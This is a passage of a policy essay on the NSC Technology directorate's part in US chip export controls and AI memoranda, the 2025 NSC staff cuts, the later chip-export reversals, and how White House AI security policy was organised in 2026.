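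Trump's officials had mostly targeted particular companies with their chip controls, and a listed company can sometimes buy through one that is not on the list. Biden's October rule applied to the whole of China and aimed to limit computing power for AI. Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at CSIS, called it a "massive policy shift" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, after decades in which Washington had largely left the chip trade to the market. Chhabra and Khan had been writing about that country-wide aim in 2020, and it is hard to name a government office other than the directorate that was pressing for it before ChatGPT.

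Sullivan's support was essential. He told The Wire China that even in 2022 he was convinced that AI would "transform basically everything" and that computing power was central to it. Estevez remembers wondering, "Shouldn't Jake be doing something else?" during a Sunday afternoon call on which Sullivan and Raimondo discussed the fine detail of one technical limit. With a less interested advisor, the same staff could have had the same plan but failed to get a rule. But some of Sullivan's conviction probably came from the directorate's staff, who kept bringing chips back to his attention.

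Commerce's share is easier to see, because it had the legal authority and wrote the rules. Its tools came from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in Trump's first term, and Estevez credits his career staff with knowing how to use them. He thought the October rule might be the most complex that BIS had ever issued. BIS also fixed the controls in 2023 and 2024, when the problem had become how to measure chips properly and track what Chinese factories were doing.

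Without the directorate, the government would probably still have restricted more sales of advanced chips to China, since officials from both parties were already moving that way. But the controls would more likely have come later and targeted one company at a time. On that reading, the directorate bears much of the responsibility for getting a country-wide rule onto the agenda in 2022, and much less for what the rule said. Chhabra described the job's value in similar terms, telling ChinaTalk that officials responsible for trade or for relations with a particular country will always take part in the discussion, and that the decision comes out differently if nobody there has the job of thinking about technology competition every day.

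### The AI memorandum of October 2024

Biden issued the National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) presented it as the country's first strategy for using AI, and managing its risks, in national security. He thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for producing it but did not divide the credit among them, so the Technology directorate's share is harder to judge than with the chip controls.

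The memorandum gave instructions to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. In mid-2025, Sullivan summarised its message on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying that American companies led the world in building advanced AI, but the government was slow to use it for national security and had to speed up. The administration also wanted the government to test the most advanced models. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did the testing and companies took part voluntarily.

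A presidential memorandum is much easier for White House staff to produce than an export rule. They can write it themselves with the agencies, and it takes effect when the president signs it. The October 2022 controls had to go through Commerce's lawyers and be published in the Federal Register, which opened a 60-day comment period. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received more than 100 written questions before their first public briefing (BIS, 2022).

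The staff have more control over a memorandum than over an export rule, but a memorandum binds only the agencies that answer to the president. An export rule binds companies, including some foreign ones, and those that break it can be fined or prosecuted. A memorandum can be used to direct the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but it cannot supply the money or the engineers, and officials who dislike an instruction can carry it out slowly. On the podcast, more than six months after leaving office, Sullivan said that the government was still behind in using AI, and blamed culture, bureaucracy and institutional obstacles. He admitted that he had used AI tools much less as national security advisor than afterwards.

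A memorandum is also easy for the next president to change. Sullivan noted in mid-2025 that the Trump administration had not discarded this one. In June 2026 Trump signed his own memorandum on AI in national security, which revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions.

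## The directorate and White House AI policy since January 2025

The Technology directorate outlasted the administration that created it. Its first head in Trump's second term was David Feith, a Republican who had worked at the Pentagon and, in Trump's first term, on East Asia at the State Department. He became senior director for technology and national security in early 2025, when Mike Waltz, Trump's new national security advisor, built his staff, and he held the post for less than three months. Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* called Feith a China expert and reported that Waltz mostly picked traditional conservatives who shared his hawkish views.

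### Why Feith lost his job

On 2 April 2025 Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, met Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to remove NSC staff she considered disloyal. Waltz attended, along with Vice President JD Vance, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Sergio Gor, who ran the White House personnel office. Gor's office then fired Feith, at least two other senior officials and several junior aides, as Lee, Madhani and Miller reported for the Associated Press in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (2025).

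Trump played down Loomer's part. He told reporters that he listens to everyone's recommendations and then decides, and that he was always letting go of people who couldn't do the job or who "may have loyalties to somebody else". Loomer appeared to take credit on social media the same day. Trump gave no reason specific to Feith in his remarks, and the NSC spokesman declined to discuss personnel.

The anonymous accounts differ on the motive. In one version, Loomer was targeting "neocons", meaning Republicans who favour an assertive foreign policy, and the firings were part of a fight between them and the party's isolationists. But a source told Jewish Insider that the firings might have little to do with foreign policy. Waltz had angered Wiles and Gor by trying to get his staff past the personnel office's vetting, and then accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group chat about strikes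 in Yemen. After that he was too weak to protect anyone. Loomer's evidence, on this account, was a list of past opposition to Trump.

None of these explanations involves chips or AI. Feith seems to have been caught up in a dispute over Waltz and loyalty, and his record in Trump's first term did not protect him.

### How far the staff shrank

The White House removed the NSC's detailees first. On 22 January 2025, the administration's third day, it called 160 of them to a staff meeting and told them to clear their desks, according to *The Purge* (Curlee 2026). Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs in the administration's first days and stayed at the White House until her own removal on 2 April. Her assistant summed up the January meeting as "Everyone's fired", but the detailees lost only their White House posts and returned to their home agencies.

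Curlee puts Biden's final staff at 186. If the two figures count the same kinds of people, the 160 were most of the professional staff. Earlier transitions were slower. Trump kept about 50 Obama officials in 2017, and most of the career staff from his first term stayed for weeks or months after Biden took over in 2021.

In May 2025 Trump removed Waltz and his deputy, Alex Wong, and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting national security advisor. Only Henry Kissinger had previously held both jobs at once. Dozens more staff left that month, including career officials the new administration had itself brought in. By June, Curlee writes, the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, the fewest since the Eisenhower administration. The Middle East team shrank from ten officers to five, and the senior director for Latin America had no working-level staff. The counterterrorism directorate and the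 office of the homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller, grew over the same period.

It is unclear whether the Technology directorate survived this, as the NSC does not publish an organisation chart. The best public list, the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025), was last updated on 21 July 2025 and includes a senior director for cyber, Alexei Bulazel, but nobody for technology. That is weak evidence that the directorate had closed, because the list also omits Feith from its section on former staff. No successor to Feith has a public profile like Chhabra's, and if someone does hold the post, they have little or no role in 2026 news coverage of AI policy.

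### The argument over the cuts

The administration's case starts from the NSC staff's purpose, which is to serve the president. Waltz sent the detailees away to ensure that everyone in the White House was committed to Trump's agenda, and detailees do have another employer to consider. The distrust goes back to 2019, when disclosures by career officials on the NSC staff led to Trump's first impeachment. Robert O'Brien, by then national security advisor, sent 40 to 45 people back to their agencies. That left about 119 policy staff, and even Curlee says the NSC still coordinated policy at that size.

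Her article contains another good argument for the administration. She quotes White House sources saying that Miller's homeland security operation ran "like clockwork" while the NSC struggled. So a loyal staff whose boss has the president's confidence can get a lot done, at least on issues the boss cares about.

Curlee mainly objects that the people who left knew things that loyalty can't replace, such as how the Treasury writes sanctions that will survive in court. She says it takes 12 to 18 months on the job to learn this. She also says that detailees stay for one to two years, so many must have left soon after they became fully useful. That supports longer details as much as it supports keeping the old system. In the first days after the January dismissals, agencies could not work out whom to call at the White House. Some of Trump's own appointees went without access to important intelligence,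 in some cases for weeks, because the officers who could have arranged it had gone.

Curlee's account of the committees matters more for technology policy than the headcount does. She says new senior directors tried to restart the interagency meetings in the administration's first weeks, but the White House chief of staff's office suspended them, and nobody could resume them without Miller's personal approval. The regular meetings of assistant secretaries never came back, although the law firm Akin Gump had advised its clients that assistant and deputy secretaries might now make more decisions. A director on the Technology directorate could get a chip proposal started at those meetings, so a director who kept the job would have had much less to do without them.

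Curlee lost her post in these events, and her examples of the damage are tariffs on allies and the war with Iran, not chips. One of her historical cases also weakens her argument. George W. Bush had about 204 policy staff, but Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld often bypassed the interagency process, and the planning for postwar Iraq failed. A full staff is no use if the most powerful people in the government ignore it, but a president with fewer than 50 experts is less likely to hear an objection in time.

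Career officials also have an older worry, that working at the NSC under one president will make the next one suspicious of them. Alexander Vindman, an Army officer on detail to the NSC, testified in the 2019 impeachment inquiry. The White House removed him in February 2020, two days after the Senate acquitted Trump, and he retired from the Army that summer. In 2025 the White House sent detailees away without accusing each of them of wrongdoing. Curlee expects agencies to have trouble finding volunteers, now that officials have seen colleagues dismissed as disloyal or singled out by activists. Chris McGuire fared better and was able to return to the State Department and work there under Trump.

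### What happened to the chip rules

Critics also say that the cuts left chip policy to trade negotiators. The best evidence on this claim comes from three decisions between May and December 2025, and it is mixed.

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Jeffrey Kessler, who had succeeded Alan Estevez as head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. Rubio had only just taken over from Waltz, so the NSC was too unsettled to defend the rule. But the rule had little support anyway. Nvidia had lobbied against it, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had criticised it in public, and even Estevez disliked some of it. A fully staffed Republican NSC might well have dropped it too.

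Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's October 2023 export limits, and sold it to China legally. Chip policy became stricter about a week after Feith, the directorate's head, was dismissed. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the company said that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from these sales and settled for 15%.

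The magnet deal and the 15% revenue share are good evidence for the critics' view. But the July decision only again allowed exports of a chip that had been legal to export under Biden, so it reversed a restriction Trump had imposed three months earlier, not any of the directorate's policies.

The H200 decision undid some of the directorate's work. The H200 scores about 15,800 on Commerce's measure of processing power, more than three times the original limit of October 2022. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the money going to the US government, and said that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping. Officials at BIS changed the licensing policy to match only afterwards, in January 2026, whereas staff under Biden had prepared the chip controls for months before anyone announced them.

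Trump left Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the offer, and the decision did not change the controls on chipmaking tools. But selling China a previous-generation chip is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan said in 2022 the United States was giving up. If Washington approves an older generation each time a new one comes out, the fixed limit will have lasted about three years.

The NSC cuts are hard to blame for all this, since Trump made the two China decisions himself and might have ignored a larger staff. People who favoured strict controls were losing influence at Commerce as well. In autumn 2025 Trump withdrew the nomination of Landon Heid, a China hawk, to the post that oversees export controls for national security. McGuire told Freifeld that this was "very concerning". The cuts probably made it easier for the president to decide without first seeing a paper that set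 out the objections of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

### Who makes AI policy now

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day. In June Trump issued an executive order on AI and security, along with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from the nonprofit Horizon, which places experts in government, sets out which offices got which tasks.

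| Office | Main tasks under the June 2026 order and memorandum |
|---|---|
| NSC | None in the order; under NSPM-11, the national security advisor reviews several documents before publication |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI; co-leads the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release |
| National Security Agency | Decides which models are powerful enough for the framework to cover; helps companies secure them |
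| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on nearly every part of the order |
| Director of national intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI |
| Commerce's standards agency | Advises on testing and on the voluntary framework |

As acting national security advisor, Rubio reviews several documents, including a joint strategy for AI security. A reviewer can delay a document or ask for changes, but the agencies that write the first draft have already chosen which questions it addresses. Under Biden, the Technology directorate was in roughly the opposite position. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly drafted much of the order itself, and the NSC's cyber staff were not central to that work.

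The memorandum is closer to Biden's policy than the chip decisions are. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also told the agencies to move faster on AI.

Formal tasks are a poor guide to influence, though. Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, and Sacks, by then an outside adviser, reportedly got an earlier version of the order delayed. Neither document assigns BIS a task or mentions export controls. Yet within weeks Commerce had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models, and Cairncross spent part of the summer in technical meetings with the company's leaders. Economic staff also handle some technology policy. In January 2026 the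 White House made Ryan Baasch a deputy director of the National Economic Council, with a larger role in technology, telecoms and competition policy, according to Jeff Mason of Reuters.

In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force", and none of the members Trump named works for the NSC. Besides Clayton, they are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's research chief, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

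The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its members began with different views. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews that Commerce manages, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that new rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Settling such disagreements between departments used to be the NSC staff's job. So far the group has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and Clayton has been mostly well received in Washington, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*.

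More people left in the months around Clayton's appointment. In August Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Andy Baker, a deputy national security advisor, was leaving. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Cairncross himself left in November. Accounts of why differ, though he could have been unwelcome and still have left on polite terms. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a friendly departure, timed so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, writes that he had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relays reports that Stephen Miller, by then the White House chief of staff, pushed him out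 for lacking the right credentials.

Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross. According to the first reports, she would start immediately as acting director, but a few days later the plan was for Clayton to run the cyber office while she awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton would then be responsible for intelligence, AI and cyber policy at the same time.

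Wiles's departure may matter more than any of these. For eight months she had been the "undisputed AI wrangler" who kept the departments working together, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. An NSC directorate does similar work through staff, written papers and regular meetings that can continue when its head leaves. Under Wiles, coordination depended much more on her own authority, so one would expect her departure to leave the "void" mentioned in the headline.

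The White House has also been drawing on agency expertise. In November, staff at the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### Programs for getting in

Three programs offer outsiders a way into federal AI work, and OPM runs two of them. Tech Force, which started in 2025, gives technologists temporary jobs in federal agencies, and the June order directed OPM to use it to hire more cybersecurity staff. NSPM-11 directed OPM to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of pre-vetted outside experts the government can call on when needed. OPM director Scott Kupor, who is in charge of both, also co-chairs Clayton's task force.

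Horizon runs the third, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which launched in June 2026 to move people with technical or policy experience into federal offices quickly. Horizon said then that the next six months might be among the best times to join the government, and that people who understand both AI and a security field such as cyber were especially scarce. Horizon has an interest in attracting applicants, but the shortage is real. The agency that defends civilian government networks had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

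Tech Force, the reserve and Horizon have no publicly known placements at the NSC. Tech Force recruits become federal employees, so they could go to the NSC on detail, though that would use up part of a short appointment. The reserve could in principle supply the NSC with advisers if the White House asked for them. Horizon's fellows go to federal offices, which could include the NSC, but the more obvious placements are at agencies with work to do under the June order, which assigned no work to the NSC.
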